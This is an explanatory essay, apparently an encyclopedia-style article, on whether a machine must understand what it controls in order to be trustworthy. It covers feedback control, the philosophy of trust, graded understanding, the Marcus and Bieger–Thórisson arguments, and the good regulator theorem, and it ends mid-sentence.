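# Whether a Machine Must Understand What It Controls to Be Trusted with It

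## What it means to hand control to a machine

Automatic control is the use of a device, in place of a person, to keep a process where people want it. The device might hold a room at a set temperature, an aircraft at a set height, or a reactor within its limits. James Watt's centrifugal governor, which held a steam engine at a steady speed, dates from 1788. Its successors include driverless cars and software that carries out long tasks on a computer network by itself, and it is much less clear what would justify leaving these in charge. Some engineers and philosophers hold that the machine has to understand the process it controls. Others think a good enough record, or a proof, is sufficient. Following the dispute requires some vocabulary from control engineering and some care over what "trust" and "understanding" mean when applied to a machine.

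### The control loop

Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees in winter. A thermometer inside it measures the air temperature. If the air is colder than 20 degrees, the thermostat switches the boiler on, and when the room reaches 20 degrees, it switches the boiler off. If someone then opens a door and the room cools, the cycle starts again.

The room and its heating form the *controlled process*, or plant. The thermometer is the *sensor* and the boiler switch is the *actuator*. The thermostat is the *controller*, which takes in the sensor's signal and drives the actuator by a fixed rule called the control law. Anything that pushes the process off its target is a *disturbance*. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois list examples for a thermostat, including opened doors, changes in the weather and the number of people in the house.

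This is a loop because the controller changes the room's temperature, which in turn changes what the controller does. That mutual influence is called *feedback*. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, on the companion site to a textbook on feedback systems, defines it as the connection of two or more dynamical systems so that each influences the other. If the connection breaks, the loop is "open". A heater on a timer works in open loop because it runs from six to eight whatever the room's temperature.

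Feedback lets a crude device cope with events that its designers never listed. The thermostat has no information about doors, but it can respond when an open door cools the room because it reacts to any gap between the measured and desired temperature. The same *Introduction* points out that feedback can also make a process unstable if engineers use it badly, and that it carries noise from the sensors into the process.

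*Engineering a Safer World*, by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, sets four conditions for controlling a process: a goal, a way to act, a way to observe, and a model of the process. On her account, the model in a simple thermostat may hold one or two variables, the current temperature and the setpoint, and perhaps a few rules about how temperature changes, while controlling air traffic may take a very large model. Both models must contain the same types of information: how the variables ought to relate, what their values are now, and how the process can change from one state to another. It is debatable whether two numbers in a thermostat count as a model, and the theorem that every good regulator is a model of its system bears directly on that question.

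### From thermostat to agent

The owner of a thermostat gives it control of one switch, which turns the heat on or off. A person chooses the target temperature, and the sensor measures temperature directly. If the thermostat fails, the house gets cold and someone notices.

An autopilot has to manage height, heading and speed together, and they interact: raise the nose and the aircraft climbs, but it also slows. Simple on-off switching would not do here, so the controller has to calculate how hard to push. One of the most common ways to do so is the PID controller, whose output u depends on the error e (the gap between the desired and the actual value):

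u = P·e + I·∫e dt + D·de/dt

P, I and D are constants that the engineer chooses. The P term corrects in proportion to the present error. The I term adds up past error and keeps correcting until, in steady conditions, none remains. The D term corrects for where the error is heading, based on how fast it is changing. People therefore delegate more to an autopilot than the switching they leave to a thermostat. The autopilot sets the size and timing of continuous corrections in a process where a mistake can kill. The crew still choose the height and the route, and can take over.

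Aircraft computers also help determine what is happening. Thomas (2020), in teaching material on hazard analysis, gives the example of a Learjet 60 that was destroyed at Columbia Metropolitan Airport in South Carolina in September 2008. A tyre exploded and damaged sensors on the landing gear, and the crew aborted the takeoff and commanded reverse thrust. The computer had recorded the aircraft as in flight, so it ignored the command and increased thrust instead. This computer was not an autopilot, and Thomas notes that many factors contributed to the accident. But he stresses that the control system operated exactly as its designers intended. The problem was that the state recorded in the computer did not match the actual state of the aircraft.

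A driverless car takes over a vaguer task. Under Rule 163 of the UK Highway Code, a driver who has overtaken should move back to the left as soon as possible without cutting in, but the rule sets no distance or time for this. Under the Code, drivers should also avoid making another driver slow down when they pull out, and whether a manoeuvre does so depends on what the other driver was about to do, which no sensor can measure. The car's controller therefore has to keep working out what its target is, as well as how to reach it. Engineers keep the problem manageable by restricting the *operating domain*, the range of conditions, such as certain streets and weather, for which they design the car and regulators approve it. Where there is no driver to take over, the passenger supplies little more than a destination.

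With a software agent, people delegate some of the goals too. Such an agent is a program that receives an instruction in ordinary words and works out the steps itself. An agent told to keep a company's network running at lower cost may choose which machines to shut down, which logs to read as its sensors and which commands to run as its actuators, and it sets itself intermediate goals along the way. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes between reliably achieving goals that someone has already set and being able to set and reset goals, including sub-goals. An entity needs both abilities to be in control. The owner of a thermostat has both and uses the thermostat as an instrument. The person who instructs an agent keeps the top-level goal but gives up many of the sub-goals, and so has to hope that these fit the overall purpose. The paper calls this fit alignment between a system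 and its subsystems.

### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Philosophers mostly use the word "trust" more narrowly than people do when they say they trust an autopilot. The usual starting point is Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). In her account, to trust someone is to depend on that person's good will, which leaves one open to betrayal. Reliance can rest instead on the other person's habits, fear or desire for profit. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, for example, relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, Baier observes, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Reliance can also outlast trust. After a poisoning, customers who no longer trust the local shop may still have to rely on it for food.

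Two other parts of Baier's account apply to machines more easily than good will does. She describes trust as a three-part relation, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C, and B usually has limited discretion in looking after C. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has failed as a babysitter, even if the intention was kind. A software agent, unlike a thermostat, has a good deal of discretion, and it can overstep in much the same way by taking on more than it was given.

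Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that nobody can trust a machine in the full sense. He rejects a proposal by the European Commission's expert group on AI that people should trust the technology itself as well as the organisations behind it. Ryan accepts that people can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. This meets the conditions of what he calls the rational account of trust, which treats trust as a prediction of performance. But he considers it only reliance, because the machine has no good will and cannot bear responsibility. He also worries that talk of trusting AI shifts responsibility away from the people who build and use it. Other philosophers disagree, including those who hold what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* calls "risk-assessment views", on which to trust someone is to rely on them because the risk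 of doing so seems low. Ferrario (2025) found it "somewhat disheartening" that philosophers were still debating the question.

This question can stay open here, because neither side denies that people rely on machines, or that some of this reliance is sensible and some of it foolish. That difference matters for handing over control, and it concerns trustworthiness more than trust. Trust is an attitude of the person who relies, while trustworthiness is a property of whoever or whatever that person relies on, and either can exist without the other. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) gives the case of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over twenty years without any medical qualification. Her patients very probably trusted her, although she was not trustworthy.

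From here on, a machine is *trustworthy* when relying on it, for a stated task and at stated stakes, is justified. The machine does not need good will. Ryan would prefer to call this a kind of reliability, and readers who agree with him can substitute "fit to rely on" throughout. The task matters because a system that keeps a car in its lane on a motorway may fail on a farm track. The stakes matter because one failure in a thousand is tolerable in a lawn sprinkler but not in a reactor's shutdown system. Whether reliance is justified depends on the evidence available about the machine, which may be more than any one user has seen. A controller that would never fail is therefore not yet trustworthy if no one could produce any evidence about it.

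### A graded notion of understanding

For "understanding" there is a definition built with machines in mind. Thórisson, Kremelberg and colleagues, in *About Understanding* (2016), start from a phenomenon, which can be any process or state of affairs. It has elements, and relations among them such as cause and effect or part and whole. Inward relations connect the elements with one another; outward relations connect them with other phenomena. An agent's knowledge consists of models, meaning information structures from which it can predict the phenomenon, plan with respect to it, explain it or re-create it. How well the agent understands then depends on two things:

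- completeness, or how much of the phenomenon the models represent;
- accuracy, or how correctly they represent the relevant parts.

Understanding is therefore a matter of degree, and a machine can understand some aspects of a system better than others. A nuclear plant's controller might model how control rods, coolant flow and power output affect one another, but not the electricity grid that the plant feeds or the river that cools it. It would understand how the reactor works internally but not how the reactor interacts with its surroundings. A thermostat is near the bottom of the scale because it represents at most one element of the room and one relation, that heating raises the temperature.

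Thórisson and colleagues emphasize causal relations. They argue that prediction is the crudest evidence of understanding, because correlations are often enough for it. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but forcing the needle back up will not prevent the storm. A controller acts on things, so it needs to know what affects what, itself included. In Thórisson and colleagues' example, a robot driving an ordinary car must have models of its own sensors and manipulators and of how these relate to the steering wheel, brakes and accelerator.

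*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) sets a less strict standard for understanding. An agent understands a property of a system if it has a model that predicts the property accurately enough, and does so because the model tracks real features of the system. The paper treats causal understanding only as a promising extension. More machines would meet this standard, but one that requires causal understanding seems better for control. Here, *understanding* will therefore mean having and using a model that captures the causal relations of a thing well enough to predict it, reach goals with it and explain it.

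None of this is a claim about consciousness. In *Do Machines Understand?* (2017), Thórisson and Kremelberg define understanding in purely functional terms and leave consciousness out of scope, though they do discuss John Searle's Chinese Room, the best-known thought experiment about rule-following without understanding. They also warn against concluding that a machine understands a task because it can do it, or that the task never required understanding because a mere machine can do it. Either conclusion leaves no separate question about understanding. Thórisson and Kremelberg distinguish understanding from performance because an agent can complete a task by blindly following instructions, and can fail at one for reasons unrelated to what it understands. Without that distinction, requiring a controller to understand would be the same as requiring it to perform well.

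If understanding is defined as a matter of degree, there is no point on the scale at which it begins. The demand that a machine understand what it controls is therefore incomplete until someone specifies how much it must understand, for which task and at what stakes.

### The machine's understanding and people's understanding

How well a machine understands the process it controls is separate from how well people understand the machine. Engineers understand a thermostat completely, though it understands almost nothing about the house. A driving system trained on a large amount of recorded traffic could be the reverse, with a rich model of how traffic behaves but no engineer able to say why it braked.

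*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies Leveson's method of accident analysis to AI, both as a controller and as something a person controls. An AI system that controls a process relies on a model of that process that comes from its training. A person who supervises the system needs a model of the AI, including its goals, its capabilities, its past behavior, and how it changes over time. The AI's control loop sits inside the person's, and a bad model in either can cause harm.

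A person placed in the outer loop may still lack a good model. This arrangement is usually called *human in the loop*. Drawing on the debate over autonomous weapons, *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) points out that a person can be in the loop without being able to influence the system or understanding it. On this view, meaningful human control also requires that the system's actions respond to the relevant human reasons ("tracking") and that the way it decides be linked to the understanding of some of the people involved ("tracing"). Because tracing concerns what people understand, a machine with hardly any understanding of its own could satisfy it.

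Much of the philosophical debate about relying on AI likewise concerns the human side. Durán and Pozzi describe two main approaches. Advocates of transparency want to expose an algorithm's workings so that people can understand its output. Computational reliabilists accept that the workings may stay opaque and look for other indicators, such as technical robustness and fit with established scientific practice. In *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Robertson (2025) similarly defends Baron's claim that people can appropriately trust an AI system nobody can explain if they have a sound inductive basis for doing so. Fan had objected that the opacity of such systems rules this out. Neither transparency nor a sound induction from past behaviour requires the machine itself to understand anything.

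The disagreement over control begins with whether a machine must understand what it controls. One position is that a machine is trustworthy only if it understands the process well enough for the task and the stakes. Another is that a long enough record of good performance in tests and in use is sufficient, whatever the machine understands. A third is that formal verification is sufficient, which means a mathematical proof that the system, as modelled, satisfies a written specification of what it must do and must never do.

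## The argument that a machine must understand what it controls

The case for requiring understanding rests on states of the controlled process that nobody foresaw. If engineers could list everything that might happen to an aircraft or a computer network, they could store a suitable response to each item, and it would hardly matter whether the machine understood anything. In numbered premises, the argument runs:

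1. A complex process will sooner or later enter states that nobody foresaw.
2. In those states, stored responses and learned correlations give the controller no guidance, while a causal model does.
3. Handing over control means relying on the machine in those states too.
4. So reliance on the machine is justified only if it has such a model.

Its supporters seldom set it out this way, and they disagree about what the model has to contain.

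### Why unforeseen states matter

Premise 1 is partly a matter of counting. A process with 50 components, each either working or broken, has 2^50 possible combinations, or about 1.1 quadrillion. An engineer checking one per second would need about 36 million years. *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues, 2016) identifies this combinatorial explosion as the main difficulty in evaluating general-purpose machines in complex surroundings.

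But a state can be missing from the engineers' list and still cause no trouble, as with the thermostat and the open door. Premise 1 has to mean states that the designers' rules don't cover either. Suppose an electrician wires the boiler backwards, so that the "on" signal turns it off. When the room is too cold, the thermostat sends the "on" signal, which keeps the boiler off all winter. Feedback works with an open door because the "on" signal still warms the room, but the reversed wiring changes that causal relation.

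The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports premise 2 in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) with a small example of how learned correlations can fail. A simple neural network learns to copy four-digit binary numbers from four examples, 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100, which are all even and so end in 0. The trained network copies new even numbers correctly, such as 1110 and 0110. Given 0011, however, it typically outputs 0010, and given 1111 it outputs 1110. The network has a separate output for each digit, and because the last output was always 0 in training, the network learned to keep it at 0. People who see the same examples conclude that the output equals the input, and they copy the odd numbers correctly.

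This supports premise 2 less firmly than it seems to. The examples fit the rule "copy every digit" and the rule "copy the first three digits and write 0" equally well. If they came from a device whose last digit was stuck at 0, the network's answer would be right and the people's wrong. Only knowledge of how the device works, the kind a causal model holds, could show which rule is correct. The model also has to be correct about the relations that matter in the new state, and a state may be unforeseen because nobody had modelled those relations. Premise 2 would be more defensible if it claimed only that, outside familiar conditions, a controller with a good causal model usually has more relevant information than one without.

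How far premise 3 holds depends on what people hand over to the machine. An airline crew can disengage the autopilot, so they rely on it only for as long as they choose. A passenger in a driverless car and the owner of a software agent that works overnight have nobody ready to step in, so they rely on the machine in whatever situation arises.

### Trust in what nobody can test

Bieger and Thórisson, AI researchers at Reykjavik University, come closest to stating the whole argument in *Evaluating Understanding* (2017). They use the causal definition of understanding that Thórisson had helped to develop a year earlier. They support premise 2 by arguing that a system can't systematically apply its knowledge to new situations unless it understands what made that knowledge true in the old ones. Otherwise, they argue, it may break down, behave unpredictably or have to start learning from scratch.

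In ordinary flight, for example, raising an aircraft's nose makes it climb, because a wing that meets the air at a steeper angle produces more lift. Beyond a critical angle, however, lift drops and the wing stalls. A controller that had learned only that raising the nose makes the aircraft climb would respond to the loss of height in a stall by raising the nose further, while one with a model of lift would lower it.

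Bieger and Thórisson ask for some way to ascertain that a machine can be trusted, which means checking that it understands what people entrust to it, understands its own limitations, and can acquire better understanding when it needs to. They ask for this because nobody can test every situation a general-purpose machine might meet, especially those that are unknown when engineers design it. If people knew that the machine had a sound causal model, they would have some basis for predicting how it would adapt to those situations.

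The condition about limitations may matter as much as the one about the task. A controller with a modest model might be safer to rely on than one with a much richer model if only the first can tell where its model stops applying, because it can then hand the problem to someone else.

Bieger and Thórisson do not demand that every machine understand what it controls. They concede that memorization can work well in tasks that do not change. Bieger and colleagues had also accepted that specialised systems need only be reliable in a specified range of situations. The argument therefore applies to machines that people expect to work across many tasks and surroundings, including some the designers never considered, and not to thermostats or lifts. A reactor controller is somewhere between these two kinds of machine, and neither paper sets a threshold.

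### Common sense and world models

Marcus reaches a similar conclusion from the failures of neural networks. He wants to build what he calls robust AI, which reliably applies what it knows to a wide range of problems and carries learning from one context to another as an ordinary adult would. He contrasts it with "pointillistic" intelligence, which works in many cases but fails in others that look much the same. One image classifier recognised school buses but not a school bus tipped on its side on a snowy road. Marcus sees no hope of robustness without "deep understanding", the ability to look at any scenario and answer a journalist's questions about who, what, where, why, when and how. He argues that systems that do not reason over detailed internal models of the world will get some things right, but that people will not be able to count on them when circumstances differ from the training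 data.

His best example of an unforeseen state is Apollo 13. The astronauts were running out of breathable air in a damaged spacecraft and needed an improvised solution to a problem with the air filters, with no earlier examples to learn from. He adds that reliability is only one prerequisite of trustworthiness, alongside values and good engineering practice.

Marcus and Davis, in *Rebooting AI* (2019), had made the case for a general audience. Ernest Davis is a computer scientist who works on common-sense reasoning. Their book contrasts closed systems with fixed rules, such as games, where AI had succeeded, and the complex, open-ended world. It presents common sense and deep understanding as the way to AI that people can trust in homes, cars and doctors' offices. In a newspaper article, *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust* (2019), they called for machines that grasp time,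 space and causality from the moment they are assembled. A young child who sees a cheese grater for the first time can work out why the holes have sharp edges, but no machine of the time, they wrote, could properly understand how an object's shape relates to its function.

Marcus and Davis conclude that people can either keep the existing approach and greatly restrict what machines may do, or try to build machines whose conceptual understanding is rich enough that nobody needs to fear how they operate. "Anything else," they write, "would be too risky." This conclusion is weaker than premise 4, because it allows people to rely on machines that lack understanding if the machines are tightly confined. It is stronger in one respect, since Marcus and Davis expect understanding to remove much of the danger as well as the unreliability.

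Some of their evidence is now dated. In 2020 Marcus cited GPT-2, a language model that placed clothes left at the dry cleaner's "at my mom's house". In June 2025, writing about much more capable systems in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, he argued that language models still lacked world models, which he defined as persistent, stable, updatable internal representations of entities in some slice of the world. His main example was chess. ChatGPT could correctly explain that a queen may not jump over a knight, then make that move in a game. The French computer scientist Mathieu Acher forced OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, into illegal moves after four moves in one game and six in another. Marcus concluded that language models "should never be fully trusted" without "robust cognitive models of the world".

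The chess case shows that being able to state a rule is poor evidence of having a model that applies it. It reveals little about later language models. *Despite its Impressive Output, Generative AI Doesn’t Have a Coherent Understanding*, published in Communications of the ACM, reported in 2024 that even the best language models formed no true model of the world and its rules, but this too reveals little about later ones. In any case, whether a machine has a world model is a separate question from whether it needs one. Many of the companies that Marcus criticises seem to want world models too. In September 2025, Quanta Magazine reported that Google DeepMind and OpenAI were betting that a world model would form by itself inside a neural network, given enough video, simulation and other data, while Yann LeCun, then at Meta, thought that a new architecture would be necessary. If Google DeepMind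 and OpenAI were right, the resulting machine could satisfy premise 4 without a hand-built model.

Marcus would probably not be satisfied with that, because he wants *explicit* models. An engineer can point to where a conventional chess program stores each piece's position, but nobody can do this for a language model. His demand therefore only partly overlaps with Bieger and Thórisson's. Marcus counts a database of names and addresses as a world model, although it doesn't represent causes. A network that had learned the causal structure of a power plant might meet Bieger and Thórisson's standard for understanding even if nobody could locate that structure in the network, but it would lack the explicit model Marcus wants.

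People who converse rely on common ground, a shared part of their models of the physical, social and mental worlds. Worden (2026) argues that to be reliable, AI systems will have to represent such common ground with their users as well as model the physical process. This matters most for agents that take instructions in ordinary words. An agent told to cut the cost of a network needs to know how the servers depend on one another and that its owner would not want it to save money by deleting the backups.

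Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) reports Marcus as saying that since late 2023 AI companies have been surrounding their language models with conventional programming, which he counts as the hybrid of neural networks and symbolic rules that he had long recommended. The column cites an estimate that 98.4 per cent of the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model requests an action and the program carries it out. The columnist, who builds such systems, adds that this outer program manages permissions, tools and memory without understanding the subject. If so, any reliability it adds gives little support to premise 2, because a permission check is not a causal model. It resembles the other option that Marcus and Davis offered in 2019, which was to restrict what the machine may do. Marcus has lately put more weight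 on outside control. He told PBS News that self-regulation by companies would not be enough (*Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026), and a week later he warned that AI would cost human lives (Moriarty, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, 2026).

### Reckoning and judgment

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes reckoning, which is skill at calculation, from judgment, which is deliberate thought in which the thinker is accountable to the actual situation and takes responsibility for getting it right. He holds that some work needs judgment, which even a complete causal model might not supply. Reckoning systems can be extremely powerful, and Smith doesn't object to using them where reckoning is enough, but he worries that people will also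 rely on them for work that needs judgment.

Smith argues that a system with judgment must understand the difference between its representations and the world they represent, and must defer to the world when the two differ. The Learjet's computer had recorded the aircraft as in flight when it was on the runway. On Smith's view, the computer did not understand that "in flight" was a claim about an aircraft and that the claim could be false.

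Engineers can build some of what this example calls for into a controller. It might compare several sensors, estimate how likely each is to be wrong, and treat its own record as doubtful when they conflict. Smith would still call this reckoning, because he expects judgment to also involve commitment and care about what happens. That commitment and care resemble the good will that Baier finds in trust between people. They may well be necessary for trust in her sense, but it is harder to see why justified reliance on a reactor controller should depend on them. The requirement is more persuasive for tasks whose goals are open to dispute, such as deciding which patients to treat first.

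### An air traffic controller's job

*Requirements for General Intelligence* (Bieger and Thórisson, 2018) works out what a machine would need for the demanding job of arrival control, which means managing the flow of incoming aircraft and keeping a minimum distance between them. Human controllers have refined their procedures over the past century, and they aim to prevent every crash, not just 99.999 per cent of them. Their directives can change from day to day, and they also have to respond to events nobody planned for.

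Suppose a new directive raises the minimum distance between aircraft from three nautical miles to five. Aircraft on approach at 150 knots cover 2.5 nautical miles a minute, so at three miles apart one can land every 72 seconds, or 50 an hour. At five miles, one can land every two minutes, or 30 an hour. A program that had learned good spacing by imitating past records would keep leaving three miles, while one whose model includes separation as a variable could take in the new number and work out the consequences, including that 20 aircraft an hour must slow down, circle or land elsewhere. Bieger and Thórisson want a machine that adapts almost at once when people tell it about such a change.

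A new directive is not quite an unforeseen state, however, because the operators know about it. Bieger and Thórisson make a similar distinction, calling a system "adaptive" if it responds well to changes people can communicate to it and "robust" if it copes with surprises and drifting conditions. Premise 1 is about surprises. Ordinary software with an adjustable distance setting could handle this directive, so the daily changes support the argument less than the unplanned events do.

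The paper groups its demands under four headings:

- *Learning in many ways*: from examples, rewards, demonstrations, explanations and unlabelled data.
- *Cumulative learning*: adding new skills to old ones without losing them, so that people can hand over one subtask at a time.
- *Flexibility*: coping with change, alerting a person when confidence is low, and letting users switch off individual subtasks.
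- *Understandability*: decisions that people can read, trace and verify.

The last item refers to the people's understanding. None of the four headings states that the machine must understand air traffic, but it is hard to see how a machine could cope with surprises and recognise its own limits without some model of how aircraft behave. The authors judged in 2018 that deep neural networks failed virtually all of these requirements, but their judgement applies to the networks of that time.

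They also note that systems that statistically outperform people may still stay out of service, because nobody can be sure they won't fail unpredictably. Refusing a machine that would cause fewer crashes over all the conditions it would ever meet would lead to more deaths. But the available statistics may come mostly from ordinary days, and refusal is reasonable if there is good reason to suspect that the machine does much worse in rare conditions. Suppose human controllers make two serious errors per million arrivals whatever the conditions. A machine makes one per million in ordinary conditions, but fails half the time in a situation that comes up once in 100,000 arrivals. The ordinary figures make the machine look twice as safe as people, but its true rate is about six errors per million, three times theirs. A causal model would be one way to close such a gap.

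To establish trust in human controllers, air traffic organisations do more than examine their mental models. Bieger and Thórisson list certification, regular evaluations, retraining, limits on working hours, and colleagues who notice unusual behaviour. Much of this is track record and supervision. These measures probably work as well as they do because examiners can assume a good deal of common sense in a human candidate, which they cannot yet do with a machine.

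### Three readings of "requires"

The claim that justified reliance requires a causal model can mean at least three things, and an objection to one may not refute the others.

- *The control reading*: no machine controls a process well without a model of it, even in familiar states.
- *The reliability reading*: no machine stays reliable in unforeseen states without a causal model.
- *The justification reading*: nobody is justified in relying on a machine in unforeseen states without good evidence that it has a causal model.

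The control reading is the broadest, and the argument does not need it. Bieger and Thórisson abandon it when they concede that memorization can handle unchanging tasks. Some results in control theory seem to support it, but how much they prove depends on what counts as a model. A structure that merely mirrors the disturbances a controller must cancel might count as a model without explaining anything.

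The reliability reading is a claim about machines, and it is the one Marcus makes most directly. A single controller that handled a wide range of surprises well without a causal model would refute it as a universal claim, but not necessarily as a claim about what usually happens.

The justification reading concerns the evidence people have for trusting a machine, which is separate from whether the machine is reliable. A network might contain an excellent causal model of a power plant, spread over billions of numbers where nobody could find it. The network would handle surprises reliably, but its owners would have no grounds for expecting it to. Another machine might get through several emergencies without any such model. Its success would count against the reliability reading, but its owners might still have little reason to expect it to get through the next emergency.

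A trustworthy machine is one that people are justified in relying on, so the conclusion in premise 4 needs the justification reading. The argument is also most vulnerable on this reading. If the evidence that a machine has a causal model comes from tests, such as the four kinds Bieger and Thórisson propose, a supporter of track records can reply that the tests are simply more track record. The best answer is that the two kinds of evidence support different predictions. A thousand good landings make another good landing likely in similar weather, while evidence that the controller represents how wind, weight and speed affect a landing gives some reason to expect success in weather it has never encountered. This answer works only if tests can distinguish a causal model from a large store of correlations.

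### Where the rivals break the argument

Engineers who restrict the operating domain deny premise 1, at least for the process they hand over. They keep a robot in a cage, or a vehicle on a fixed track, so that it meets only conditions they have planned for. Bieger and colleagues accept this approach where people can control the variation in the surroundings or know it well, and Marcus and Davis offer it as the alternative to understanding. But designers define the domain by the conditions they have thought of, and unforeseen states can still arise inside it. The Learjet accident happened on a runway, which any domain its designers drew would have included. Restriction makes unforeseen states rarer, but how rare they need to be depends on the stakes, and an agent with access to the open internet may have no meaningful boundary.

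One objection to premise 3 is that the machine could make a safe stop. If it hands back control or shuts down whenever it leaves familiar conditions, people never rely on it to steer through unfamiliar ones. Bieger and colleagues recommend something like this as a realistic goal: a system that notices when things go wrong, then asks for help or returns to a safer situation. Such a system needs a safe state it can reach in time. A robot mower can stop almost anywhere, but an aircraft on final approach cannot stop at all, and a reactor needs cooling long after shutdown because its fuel keeps producing heat.

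The machine also needs some way to recognise trouble. This can take very little understanding, since a monitor that measures the distance between two aircraft need not represent why the distance is shrinking. But it catches only dangers that show up in its measurements early enough. Runtime assurance uses a simple, checked monitor of this kind, which takes over from a complex controller near a safety limit. This reduces the understanding required from a model of the whole process to a reliable sign that the controller is near the edge of what it can handle.

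Those who want people to supply the understanding can accept the first three premises and still reject the conclusion. They say that someone must have a causal model for the unforeseen states, but it need not be the machine. The air traffic design works partly this way, because the machine takes over subtasks alongside a human controller and alerts the controller when its confidence is low. This depends on the controller having an up-to-date picture of the traffic and enough time to use it.

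Supporters of a track record dispute premise 2. They argue that a long and varied enough record will include many states that the designers did not foresee, and that good performance in those states is evidence about the next ones, whatever goes on inside the machine. The computer scientists Joseph Sifakis and David Harel have examined the prospects for formal verification of autonomous systems. Formal verification makes premise 1 less threatening, because a proof covers every state that satisfies its assumptions, including states that no engineer foresaw. The proof does not cover a state that violates those assumptions, such as one in which a landing gear sensor indicates flight while the wheels are on the ground.

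## What control theory proves about controllers and models

The control reading of the argument for understanding is that no machine controls a process well without a model of it, even in familiar states. If that were a theorem, every working thermostat, autopilot and reactor controller would already contain a model, and people could only argue about how good the model was. Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to have proved it in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. They worked in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, where designers had treated model-building as one option among many. They proved much less than the title states, but AI researchers have since proved stronger results about more capable controllers.

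### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby describe a process in some state s, a regulator (their word for a controller) that takes an action r, and an outcome z that s and r jointly determine. At an airport, s might cover the positions of the aircraft and the fuel left in their tanks. Each state turns up with a fixed probability. The regulator succeeds to the extent that it keeps the outcome from varying, which Conant and Ashby measure by the outcome's entropy:

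H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. The entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs, and highest when all outcomes are equally likely.

Suppose the process has three equally likely states, s = 0, 1 or 2, and the regulator has three possible actions, r = 0, 1 or 2. The outcome is (s + r) mod 3, the remainder after dividing s + r by 3. If the regulator always picks action 0, the outcome equals s and its entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the regulator responds to state 0 with action 0, to state 1 with action 2 and to state 2 with action 1, the outcome is always 0 and its entropy is zero. This second regulator's action is a function of the state, and because each state has its own action, someone who saw only the action could tell which state the process was in.

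Conant and Ashby prove that, among the regulators that minimize the entropy of outcomes, the simplest chooses its action as a function of the state. Suppose a regulator responds to the same state sometimes with an action that leads to outcome A and sometimes with one that leads to outcome B. If in that state it always produced whichever of the two is more common overall, the outcomes would be more unevenly distributed and their entropy would fall. A regulator with minimum entropy therefore produces only one outcome from each state. It may still switch between actions that lead to that outcome, but a simpler regulator would use just one of them.

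They call this function from states to actions a model of the process. On their account, if regulation succeeds, such a model exists, whether someone built it deliberately or it developed as the regulator improved. They apply the same reasoning to the brain, which they treat as the regulator of an animal's survival.

### Models with nothing in them

Now let the outcome be (s × r) mod 3. A regulator that always picks action 0 gets outcome 0 in every state, so it is optimal and needs no sensor. But "0 whatever the state" is still a function of the state, so this regulator counts as a model of the process. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *General agents contain world models* and do not accept a fixed rule for choosing actions as meaningful evidence of a model.

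The same example has an optimal regulator that isn't a model even by Conant and Ashby's definition. In state 0 every action leads to outcome 0, so a regulator can choose at random there and still be optimal. Conant and Ashby acknowledge such regulators and call them "unnecessarily complex", but their existence makes the word "every" in the paper's title false.

An outcome can also have low entropy without being good. In the first example, a regulator could hold the outcome at 1 as easily as at 0. A thermostat that kept a house at exactly 5 degrees all winter would achieve the lowest possible entropy. Conant and Ashby discuss a set of "good" outcomes early in the paper, but their proof uses entropy instead.

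In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) points out another gap. The proof lets the regulator respond directly to the true state, so a regulator that copied its input to its output could count as a model. He thinks the original paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has seen on a work of mathematics. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* (2022) calls the main result correct but trivial.

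### When a controller has to remember the state

In Wentworth's first repair, the regulator receives data about the state instead of the state itself. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves exactly like one that works out the state from the data and acts on that alone. If the data leave the state uncertain, it behaves like one that calculates the probability of each state and acts on those probabilities. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* takes up this version and also allows for chance in the outcomes. But a regulator could behave this way without containing a model, for example by using a stored table of data and actions.

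His second repair closes that gap by adding a delay. The regulator receives its data, has to decide what to keep in memory, and only later learns which task it must perform. Wentworth proves that its memory must match the probabilities of the various states, given the data, under four conditions:

- the regulator makes the best possible decisions;
- information arrives in at least two stages;
- the regulator stores as little as it can;
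- the possible tasks are varied enough that any difference in those probabilities would change the best action in at least one of them.

The multiplication example shows the effect of the last condition. If the task is always to get outcome 0, the regulator can leave its memory empty. But if a later command may ask for outcome 1, its memory has to distinguish state 1 from state 2, because getting outcome 1 requires action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. It can still record state 0 as either one, because every action gives the same outcome in state 0. The memory reflects only the features of the process that some task depends on.

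A thermostat can work with so little of a model partly because its one task never changes and it can read the temperature again whenever it needs to. An agent that reads a network's logs in the morning and receives its instructions in the afternoon is much closer to the situation in which Wentworth's theorem requires a model.

### Beliefs that an observer supplies

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, take a different approach and prove a result that applies to every good regulator, as they define it. In their set-up, the controller acts according to its internal state, the process changes and returns a sensor reading, and the controller updates its state. An observer decides which combinations of controller state and process state count as good. The controller is a good regulator if there is some set of good combinations that the controller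 and process never leave once they are in it.

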